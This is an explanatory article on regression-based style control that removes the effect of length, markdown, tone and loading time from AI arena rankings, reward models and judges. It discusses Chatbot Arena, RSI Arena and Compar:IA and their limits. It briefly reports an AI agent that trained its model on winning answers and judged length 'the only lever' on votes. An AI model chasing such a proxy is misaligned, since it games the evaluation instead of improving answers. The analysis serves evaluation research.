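# Statistical controls for length, formatting and tone in AI preference rankings, reward models and judges

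## How preferences become scores and where presentation enters

Developers compare and train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) largely through preferences. A person or another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a statistical procedure turns thousands of these choices into scores. This approach suits requests with no single correct answer, such as a cover letter or advice about a lease. Its best-known weakness is that people and AI judges react to presentation as well as content. They tend to favour answers that are longer or have more bold text, headings and lists, and tone can also influence them. Since about 2024, the operators of several rankings have used regression to remove this influence from the scores, and researchers have built similar corrections into model training.

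Controlling for length and formatting can change which model ranks first. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked conference-goers and online visitors to compare eleven chat models, ten trained by AI agents and one, NVIDIA Instruct, trained by NVIDIA. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. On the raw votes, NVIDIA Instruct led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. Both pairs of scores are correct, but they measure different things, and most problems with statistical controls come from confusing the two.

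### Where the scores come from

The most public scores come from crowd votes in arenas. In each comparison, called a battle, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user picks a winner or declares a tie. Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS started and which now runs as Arena.ai, works this way, as does the French government's arena, Compar:IA. Each model gets one strength score based on the votes, and the models are ranked by score.

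Preferences also serve as training labels. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to give the preferred one a higher score. This score rates a single answer rather than a whole language model. Developers then train another language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. Alternatively, they skip this training and use best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Any preference for long answers in the labels can carry over to the finished product.

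An AI judge replaces the crowd with a language model, which is far cheaper. One benchmark that uses an AI judge is AlpacaEval, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) set out to correct. It has a fixed list of 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, expressed as a percentage, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

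In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a model, usually with less information than the debaters) decides who is right. Debate differs from the other settings because the experimenter normally knows the correct answer, so the score can be the judge's accuracy as well as a debater's win rate. This makes the harm from superficial persuasion easier to see, because when a fluent debater wins with the wrong answer, it counts as an error by the judge.

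### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of these scores rest on one formula. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength score and predicts a win from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on an arena for computer-use agents, recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the model while studying chess tournaments, and that Bradley and Terry developed it independently in 1952.

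The formula makes odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. An arena can therefore rank two models that have never been compared directly. But the mathematician Ford found that a finite best-fitting set of scores exists only if a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every model to every other. A model that has never lost has no finite score, since a higher one would always fit better.

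In practice, the fit is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle is a row, and each model has a column that holds +1 if that model answered on the left, −1 if it answered on the right and 0 if it was not in the battle. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. Huang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, while *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, leaves ties out.

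The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward model's scores are even less constrained, because the formula compares only answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels therefore cannot fix the level of the scores for any prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and 50 to the score of every answer to another, and still fit the labels equally well. The labels may also fail to show why an answer won. If the better answer in the training pairs is nearly always the longer one, a reward for length and a reward for quality fit about equally well.

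The same regression can include length as a variable with its own coefficient. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* reported a coefficient of 0.249 for answer length. Length is measured as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, and the coefficient is for a change of one standard deviation in that measure.

- *Odds:* e^0.249 is 1.28, so the longer answer has about 28% higher odds of winning. This is not 28 percentage points. In an even match, it lifts the chance of a win from 50% to about 56%; for a model that would win 80% of the time anyway, it lifts it to about 84%.
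- *Rating points:* arenas report scores on a scale that descends from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. To get there, multiply by 400/ln 10, which is about 173.7. A coefficient of 0.249 is therefore worth about 43 points.

On this scale, a 100-point lead means an expected 64% of the votes, and NVIDIA Instruct's raw lead of 21 points means 53%. The coefficients are easy to convert incorrectly because Huang and colleagues' formula puts a factor of ln 10 in front of the model scores but not the style terms, so the two sets are in different units. Their length estimate from the same round of votes, 0.169, converts to 29 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 64. It comes from 795 votes, too few to tell whether a one-standard-deviation difference in length added nothing or about 60 points.

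### What "controlling for" a feature means

A presentation feature is any measurable property of how an answer is delivered: its token count (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), its bold text, lists, emoji or tone. To control for length, an analyst adds the difference in length to the prediction:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + γ × length difference)

The regression estimates the model scores and the length coefficient γ together. The adjusted ranking uses only the model scores, which is equivalent to predicting each match as if both responses were the same length. Arenas call this method style control when it covers a few presentation features. Length-controlled win rates for AI judges are also predictions with the length difference set to zero.

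The adjusted score gets its evidence from the part of model identity that the length difference does not account for. This is easiest to see when the adjustment is done by partialling out. The analyst predicts which model wrote which answer from the length difference alone, subtracts that prediction from the actual model identity, and relates the votes to the remainder. In ordinary linear regression, this gives exactly the same coefficient as controlling for length directly (the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem). In logistic regression the equality is no longer exact, but the intuition carries over.

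Researchers can also control for the model when estimating a feature's effect. In the Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in average sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning. After they accounted for which model had written each answer, the figure was 2.3%. Models that write long sentences win more often, but apparently mostly for other reasons.

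Partialling out also shows when an adjusted score is weak. The score relies on battles in which a model's usual length advantage was small or absent. If a model always writes three times as much as its rivals, there are hardly any such battles, and the regression extrapolates a straight line into a region without data. Epidemiologists call the missing condition positivity. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the requirement that every value of the exposure be possible for every combination of the other variables.

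### Confounder or mediator?

Whether to control for a variable depends on its place in the chain of causes. A confounder influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Age, for example, affects both who takes a drug and who falls ill, so a study that doesn't control for age will misjudge the drug's effect. A mediator lies between cause and outcome and carries part of the effect. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with equal blood pressure removes the benefit the study was meant to measure. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022), a standard text on choosing controls, calls this mistake overcontrol bias.

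Length has gone by both names. LMSYS introduced it as a confounder, and conceded that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues drew it as a mediator. For the question of how a model's identity affects votes, the mediator reading is the better one, because the arrow runs from the model to the length: the model decides how much to write. In most battles nothing runs the other way. The arena draws the two models by lot, so neither the user nor the prompt influences which model answers, and the raw score has no confounding of that kind to remove. (Lots do not settle every battle. In the Compar:IA data users chose the pair themselves in 19% of decisive votes.)

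So the raw ranking shows which model's answers these voters prefer. An analyst who controls for length wants to know which model would win if the answers had the same length. Cinelli and colleagues call this kind of target a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the cause while an intervention holds the mediator (here, length) fixed. A developer who can change a model's verbosity with one line of instructions may care much more about the same-length comparison than about the raw one.

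The comparison at equal length is also not well defined. Two answers can reach the same length because someone pads the short one, tightens the prose of the long one or deletes half of its content, and voters are unlikely to treat these changes alike. Igelström and colleagues list this as a failure of consistency, because an exposure that comes in several versions has no single effect. The winner might also depend on the length chosen. A model that is excellent in fifty words may have nothing to add in a thousand, and a regression with one score per model cannot represent that difference.

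**When the regression gives the wrong answer.** Even with the question settled, the estimate can miss. Cinelli and colleagues derive what happens in simple linear models, using the formula for an adjusted coefficient. With every variable standardised and r standing for a correlation, it is

adjusted effect of X on Y = (r_XY − r_XZ × r_ZY) / (1 − r_XZ²)

X is which of two models wrote the answer, Z is the answer's length and Y is the vote. The invented numbers below give the same raw advantage of 0.20 in three scenarios.

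| What is going on | Raw advantage | True advantage at equal length | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes longer answers (0.5), and length alone sways voters (0.4) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| The model writes more complete answers (0.5), completeness wins votes (0.4) and also makes answers longer (0.8); length itself does nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| As in the top row, but something unmeasured also raises both length (0.6) and votes (0.5) | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

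In the top row, the control works as intended. The whole advantage came from verbosity, and the control reduces it to (0.20 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.75 = 0.

In the middle row, length is only a by-product of completeness. Controlling for length therefore partly controls for completeness too, which removes more than half of a deserved advantage. An analyst who saw 0.09 would conclude that length explained most of the lead, when it explained none of it. Removing real quality along with the feature is called over-adjustment. It is a real possibility with language models, because a fuller answer generally takes more words. Zilinskas and colleagues kept length out of their narrower formatting analysis for this reason. Lamparth and colleagues say length contributes to true quality through comprehensiveness but also carries the effects of hedging and flattery.

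The bottom row shows a worse problem, an unmeasured cause. LMSYS gave the standard example, in which a worked explanation on a reasoning question may make an answer both longer and better. Suppose that some answers contain one and some do not, independently of which model wrote them. The regression omits the explanation, so it attributes the explanation's effect on votes to length, and the length coefficient comes out at 0.8 when the true effect is 0.4. The model that writes long answers is then penalized twice as much as it should be, and a model with no real disadvantage ends up at −0.20. In causal diagram terms, length is a collider, a common effect of the model and the explanation, and conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes that was not there before. A long answer from a usually terse model is more likely to contain a worked explanation than an equally long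 answer from a model that always writes long answers.

This kind of distortion, which remains after an analyst controls for the measured features, is called residual confounding. Missing variables are one source, and Igelström and colleagues also include poor measurement and poor modelling of the included variables. This matters here because a token count is a crude measure of verbosity, and a count of bold phrases doesn't distinguish useful emphasis from decoration.

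Over-adjustment can move a difference in any direction, so an adjusted ranking is not always too cautious. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not always towards the null* by simulating the effect of education on breast cancer risk. In their simulation, education lowers smoking, smoking raises risk, and education raises risk by other routes. The total effect was an increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking turned it into 13, because the adjustment removed the reduction in risk that came from less smoking. An arena has the same structure whenever a model with strong content loses votes for being terse. Controlling for length removes that penalty, so the model's adjusted lead will exceed the lead that voters gave it.

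Smit and colleagues also warn that odds ratios, the scale underlying Bradley–Terry scores, can change when a variable is adjusted for, even if that variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator. Suppose that A's true lead over B is 1 in log-odds (174 points) and that differences in length, unrelated to which model wrote what, shift each battle by 2 in either direction. The raw lead is then 0.45, or 78 points, even though nothing is confounded. Shifts of 0.249 would reduce A's lead by only 2 or 3 points, so the artefact is probably too small to worry about for length alone, but it deserves a check when the regression includes a dozen features.

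### Three tests for a control

The votes alone are not enough to determine which of these scenarios is true, so a control needs evidence from outside the regression. Three kinds are available.

**Content-fixed comparisons** change an answer's presentation while trying to keep its content the same, then check whether votes or scores change. If an answer gains votes when the only change is added bold text, the bold text caused the gain. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and markdown (the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text), and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues still described such an experiment as missing. The method works best for formatting and is much harder to apply to length, because extra words that add no content are padding, which voters may have good reason to dislike.

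**Agreement with independent capability measures** means checking whether the adjusted ranking is closer than the raw one to results on benchmarks with right answers, such as science questions or programming tasks. The measures must be independent of preferences, which rules out a second arena because its voters may share the same tastes. These benchmarks also miss part of helpfulness. An answer that clearly explains a correct result is worth more than one that only states it, but a control that removed the value of clarity could still pass this test.

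**Behaviour under optimisation** is what happens when a developer trains a policy against the corrected score, or uses that score to pick the best of N answers. The optimised policy produces answers unlike those used to fit the correction, and these can score well in new ways. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no statistic computed on a fixed evaluation set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere or removed real quality, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. To distinguish them, the evaluator must measure the optimised policy's true quality and its off-target features, which are presentation features that the correction did not target but may have changed. When they trained a small model with a length penalty, its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model also became more confident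 in its answers, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

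## Adding style features to arena rankings

In the summer of 2024, some Chatbot Arena users thought that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked too high and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked too low. LMSYS responded in August by adding presentation features to the regression behind the ranking. Most later arena controls are variations on this method.

### Style control step by step

The calculation has five steps.

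1. For both answers in a battle, count the tokens, markdown headers, markdown lists and bold passages.
2. For each feature, take the normalised difference (A − B)/(A + B), where A is the left-hand answer's count and B is the right-hand answer's.
3. Standardise each difference across all battles, so that one unit is one standard deviation.
4. Fit P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold), choosing all the model scores and all four coefficients together. The best fit has the lowest cross-entropy loss, a measure that is large when the formula gave a low probability to what voters actually chose.
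5. Rank the models by their scores alone.

Because of the division in step 2, the length measure depends only on the ratio between the two answers' lengths. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens both times. An answer twice as long as its rival scores 0.33, one five times as long scores 0.67, and one ten times as long scores 0.82. The score cannot exceed 1. The length penalty therefore grows more than twice as much when an answer goes from equal length to double as when it goes from five times to ten. AlpacaEval instead divides the raw gap by its standard deviation and passes the result through a tanh function.

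The same formula works less well for formatting counts. One bold phrase against none gives (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, and so do twenty bold phrases against none. When the other response has no bold text, a response that bolds a single warning therefore gets the same correction as one that bolds half of every paragraph.

In a regression with all four style features, length had a coefficient of 0.249, or about 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were far smaller, at between 3 and 5 points each. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and markdown was secondary.

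The length and markdown coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headers and 0.056 for bold. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so when length is left out, the markdown coefficients include part of its effect. Leaving markdown out raised the length coefficient much less, from 0.249 to 0.267.

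The ranks moved a good deal more than the small markdown coefficients might suggest:

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

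At that time, the arena let models share a rank when the votes could not separate them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were all sixth on the raw votes. Style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to fourth, GPT-4o-mini down to eleventh and Grok-2-mini down to eighteenth. On hard prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first.

These results matched the complaints that had prompted the work, but agreement with users' impressions is weak evidence that a control is right. The rankings also depend on which features the analyst includes. Claude 3 Opus is fourteenth, eighth or tenth in the table, all calculated from the same votes.

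### A worked example

Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of their battles. A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's, and the two models' answers are formatted alike.

- A win rate of 64% means log-odds of ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575, which is 100 rating points.
- The length term accounts for 0.249 of this, or 43 points.
- The remainder is 0.326. That is 57 points, or an expected win rate of 58% at equal length.

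Now suppose that longer answers win partly because they cover more of what the user asked, and that this accounts for half of the length coefficient. Then half of the 43 points that style control removed from A's lead were due to quality. A's fair lead would be about 78 points, or a win rate of 61%, and the adjusted ranking would understate it by more than 20 points.

The example also breaks the positivity condition because A was never brief in any battle, so the 0.249 has to come from other models' battles. The correction assumes that voters reward A's extra words at the average rate. If other models write long answers because they are thorough, while A merely pads, then A gained less from its length than the average model did but still loses the same 43 points. If A is the thorough one, the 43 points may include a lot of credit it deserved.

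### Tone and emoji

By early 2025, new models had begun to write more warmly and excitably. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to the same regression. To measure tone, they gave each chat log to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked it to put the chatbot's replies into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was happy or sad.

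| Feature | With length and formatting included | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Length still had by far the largest coefficient in the full regression, at 0.238. If Chen and colleagues scaled tone the way LMSYS had scaled length, a very positive tone is worth about 5 points and length about 41. The emoji coefficient is practically zero, but voters may still care about emoji. Both regressions also include tone, and answers full of emoji are usually cheerful, so the coefficient shows only that emoji add practically nothing beyond the cheerful tone.

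Although these coefficients were modest, some models changed rank when the regression controlled for style and tone together. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

Chen and colleagues also compared the tones directly. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 100 points, which looks far too large compared with the coefficients. This is probably because these raw win rates don't control for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. The newer, more expressive models may have been better overall.

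Very negative answers did surprisingly well. They beat negative answers 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%, though they lost to both kinds of positive answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users sometimes asking for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me".

In a roast, a harsh tone is part of the content, so adjusting for tone also adjusts for whether the model did what the user asked. The regression has a single coefficient for very negative answers, which averages the votes that harshness wins when users want it with the votes it loses when they don't. That average is close to zero, so the control barely changes the position of either a model that insults people unprompted or one that roasts them on request. A better regression would also label the request and estimate separate effects for a tone the user asked for and one the user didn't.

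The labels are another weak point, because Chen and colleagues published the classifier's instructions but no comparison of its labels with human readers' labels. Random mistakes would make the estimated effect of tone too small, so some of the preference for cheerfulness would remain in the scores of cheerful models. Systematic mistakes could do more harm, and the class definitions make them more likely. The instructions describe a negative tone as "slightly dismissive" or "frustrated". An answer that brushes off a question is both dismissive and unhelpful, and a control that doesn't separate the two would raise the model's score to offset votes it deserved to lose. Similarly, the description of a very positive tone includes "highly encouraging", which covers both good teaching and flattery.

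### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The best-known case of a model made for the arena is the experimental Maverick, which Meta entered in spring 2025 as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users thought it was the model Meta was releasing to the public. When they tried the public version, they found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the arena.

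LMArena, by then a company grown out of LMSYS's project, published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clear that the model was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the ranking. According to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked 32nd. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality".

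Style control accounted for some of this. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, with 1,307 points, after adjustment for length and formatting. But that three-place drop is small compared with the thirty places between the two versions. Either the four features missed most of what Meta had tuned, or the versions also differed in the substance of their answers. The ranks alone are not enough to tell which, because nobody held the content fixed. At the least, the case is a reason to doubt that a model tuned for voters' tastes will gain only through the features an arena measures.

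A developer can also exploit those tastes without deliberately tuning for them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published the same month, documented that providers privately tested models on the arena without disclosing it and reported scores selectively. If a provider tests ten variants and publishes the one that voters like best, it selects for everything that pleases voters, including whatever the style features don't measure. The paper also found large disparities in access to arena data, which it linked to overfitting.

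Arena has since made its rules stricter. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a provider that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Providers may still test several anonymous variants before a release. The policy would prevent another mismatch like Maverick's, but a provider could still release the crowd-pleasing version to everyone.

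### Style control as the default

The leaderboard has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Most readers therefore first see an estimate of how models would compare at equal length and formatting, and have to look elsewhere for what voters actually preferred.

LMArena computes its scores with the open-source package *Arena-Rank*, which implements style control as a general extension for "contextual features". Any measurable property of a battle can be added as a feature, and outsiders can rerun the ranking on the public vote data with features they choose. In March 2026 the arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles midway through, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in the resulting votes. Voters favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier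 turns. When these votes began to count in May, the arena added a term for each bias.

Controlling for position is far safer than controlling for length. Appearing on the left has nothing to do with how good an answer is, so removing its effect doesn't remove any differences in quality. The same-company term is less clear-cut. Users might value a model that continues smoothly in the voice of the previous turns, but the model gets that advantage from the random draw, and another model would have had it in another chat.

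According to the changelog, the arena also removed style control from its search ranking, in which models browse the web and cite what they find, in August 2025. It returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. If the effect of length differs between search and chat, it may well also differ within the text ranking, for example between requests for a poem and a proof, but the main regression uses one length coefficient for both.

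Other changes affect how much a difference in rank means. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often, which made the ranking more even-handed but widened the confidence intervals. Arena later replaced shared ranks with a unique rank for each model and a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst place compatible with the intervals. A model's best place, for example, is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Two models with overlapping spreads count as tied.

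The spread accounts for chance variation in which votes were collected, but not for the choice of style features, which in 2024 was enough to move Claude 3 Opus between eighth and fourteenth place.

### Controlling for loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) extended the approach to factors outside the text of the answer. Showdown runs inside a chat application, where it occasionally interrupts a conversation and offers two answers to the next message. One comes from the model the user was already talking to, so the pairs are not wholly random. The regression includes a term for that model and also controls for differences in token count, markdown and loading time.

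Length again had a strong effect. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also preferred the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI doubts that anybody likes waiting and guesses that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, though it concedes that unobserved confounders could explain the association.

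One of these confounders is lengthy reasoning before an answer, which takes time and can also improve the answer. Scale AI found that the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on its harder prompts, though such prompts were too rare to decide the overall ranking. If better reasoning causes both the wait and the vote, controlling for the wait removes some of the benefit of the reasoning. The loading-time control alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh and the ordinary version from second to fourth. Some of that fall might correct for slow answers seeming better than they are, and some might be over-adjustment, but the regression can't show how much.

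Controlling for markdown is a better use of the same method. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through their API, and Scale AI showed it to voters unchanged. This put the models at a disadvantage that a developer could fix with one instruction. Controlling for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but it was ninth again in the combined regression, which also controlled for length and loading time.

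### RSI Arena: the same control with fewer votes

RSI Arena (Huang et al., 2026) is the most informative recent test of the method because it reports the uncertainty of every style coefficient and its models changed between two rounds. After the first round, each of the ten AI agents received its own model's battles, including the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. New visitors then voted on the resulting models in a second arena. NVIDIA Instruct took part in both rounds unchanged and served as the fixed reference for comparing them.

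The researchers used the four features of 2024, with sensible refinements such as removing code blocks before counting markdown. They estimated the coefficients afresh from each round's votes:

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | First round, 795 votes (95% interval) | Second round, 1,096 votes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
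| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The individual coefficients are hard to trust. Within about two weeks, bold text went from a sizeable advantage to none, and the coefficient for length more than doubled. The sum of the four coefficients changed much less, from 0.68 in the first round to 0.73 in the second. The votes seem to have contained a fairly stable preference for answers that are both long and heavily formatted, but too little information to divide it among features that usually occur together. The division hardly matters for a model that is average in every respect, but it determines how large a correction a model gets if it writes long plain paragraphs or short answers full of bullet points.

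The top two models in the first round are nearly tied after adjustment (1,095 to 1,094), but their intervals are wide. They run from 1,040 to 1,154 for the model that GPT-6 Astra trained and from 990 to 1,200 for NVIDIA Instruct, so the data are compatible with a clear lead for either.

In the second round, the raw and style-controlled ratings of this pair diverged. The Astra-trained model's median answer had shortened from 519 tokens to 305. It was now 93 points behind NVIDIA Instruct on the raw votes (1,041 to 1,134), but 7 points ahead after style control (1,061 to 1,054). The researchers also ran extra battles among the leading models, and in 65 between these two, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and lost 18. Some of the extra battles used web search, so the ratings leave them out, but their results agree with the raw scores. Style control attributes practically all of the raw deficit to presentation.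 That may be correct, but it is a large adjustment to base on coefficients with such wide intervals.

The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained is the hardest case to interpret. It came last in the first round, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens in that round to 508 in the second. Between the rounds, its gap to NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 386 points to 81 on the raw votes, and from 207 to 35 with style control. Style control thus removed 133 points of a 305-point improvement. The remaining 172 points could reflect better quality or a preference for length that the control failed to remove.

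Much of it was probably an improvement in quality. In the first round, a fifth of the model's answers were under 150 characters (about 25 words), though visitors often asked for analyses, explanations and advice. Answers that short must often have left out what people needed. The agent also wrote a new system prompt that told the model never to refuse a harmless request. On LiveCodeBench, where programs check the submitted code, the model's score rose from 14.9 to 26.9.

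The model's general ability changed little, however. Across twelve benchmarks, the typical score closed only 4 percentage points more of the gap between the untrained base model and NVIDIA Instruct, and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 23.0 to 20.3. The training method could easily have taught the model to write longer answers whether or not the length improved them, because the agent trained it on the answers that had won its battles, and the winning answer in that arena was usually the longer one. Elsewhere, the study quotes an unnamed agent's conclusion that length was "the only lever" on votes.

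Comparing all ten models gives a rough check on whether style control removed the effect of length. If it had, there would be no particular reason to expect larger adjusted gains from models that lengthened their answers, unless the extra words were useful. The five models that wrote longer answers in the second round had a median adjusted gain of 60 points, compared with 9 for the five that wrote shorter ones. Both groups had exceptions. The model that Step 5 Preview trained gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and Kimi K3's model wrote more and lost 13. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and all the gains depend on NVIDIA Instruct's own score, which is uncertain. An error of 28 points in that score would be enough to produce the median gain across the ten models, though not a gain of 172.

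Another reason for caution is that the regression assumes each step in the normalised difference has the same effect, whatever the question and however short the answer. When the question asks for an explanation, going from 61 tokens to 200 may matter far more than a linear regression allows, because the shorter answer leaves out most of the explanation. The excess would then go into the model's own score, where it would count as a weakness in the first round and an improvement in the second.

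Most of the 172 points probably came from answering people's questions in full, which is real helpfulness even though it required hardly any new knowledge. Some of the rest may well be leftover length preference, and more votes of the same kind would not separate the two effects. A more direct test would be to show voters the 508-token answers next to condensed versions that keep every fact. If the condensed versions did just as well, the gain came from the content.

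## Whether adjusted rankings track capability better

RSI Arena's coefficients were unsteady partly because each round had only about a thousand votes. The Compar:IA study by Zilinskas and colleagues has 137,293 French-language votes, nearly all of them on 116 models. It also compares the adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes.

Compar:IA users can continue a conversation with both models before they vote, and in 11% of battles the conversation continued after the vote. The researchers therefore rebuilt each answer as it stood when the user voted and measured only that text. They counted tokens, headers, lists, bold text, code blocks and emoji, and measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

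Unlike LMSYS, they did not divide each difference by the two answers' combined count before standardising it. A lead of twenty bold phrases therefore counts for more than a lead of one, but 500 extra tokens count the same whether the other answer has 100 tokens or 2,000. Their coefficients are not comparable with LMSYS's.

### Coefficients depend on what else is in the regression

The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation, after accounting for which model wrote each answer.

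| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 battles that have every measurement. On those battles, bold text scores +20.4% when the regression includes only formatting and +11.0% when it includes everything. Both regressions use the same votes, so the drop of nearly half comes from the added variables.

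As in LMSYS's regression, the credit went to features that usually accompany bold text. When a long, bolded, bulleted answer beats a short plain one, the vote is equally good evidence for an effect of length, bold text or bullets. Only battles in which these features don't all favor the same answer, such as a short answer full of bold text against a long plain one, help separate their effects, and those battles may be unusual in other ways. With this many votes the intervals are narrow (8.8% to 13.6% for bold in the full regression), but they describe the uncertainty for one particular list of features, and a longer list would move the estimate again.

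The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because words start to repeat, so its coefficient of −26.3% partly reflects length. Reading it simply as French voters' dislike of a varied vocabulary would therefore be misleading. The length coefficient of +8.3% is equally hard to interpret, because the ratio's coefficient captures some of length's association with votes.

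The choice of which features to control for also affects the ranking. Formatting control alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Full control moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including GPT-5.3, which rose 43. These rank changes exaggerate the differences in score, because many models have similar scores. In the June 2026 table in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, 11 points separate 15th place from 24th, so the higher-ranked model would be expected to win 51.6% of the votes between the two. The raw and formatting-controlled scores imply different winners in only 5.3% of the study's battles.

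### Vocabulary variety may be substance

The largest positive coefficient in the full regression, +16.8%, is for the moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR. To calculate it, the researchers slid a 50-token window along each answer, took the share of distinct words in each window, and averaged the shares. Because the window size is fixed, MATTR is almost unrelated to answer length (rank correlation 0.05).

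The association persisted when the analysis was varied. It was +12.7% with a different measure of variety, +11.7% after the researchers removed function words such as "le" and "de", and +13.3% after they removed capitalised words, a crude way to exclude names. In battles where the platform had paired the models at random, it was +16.0%, close to the full figure.

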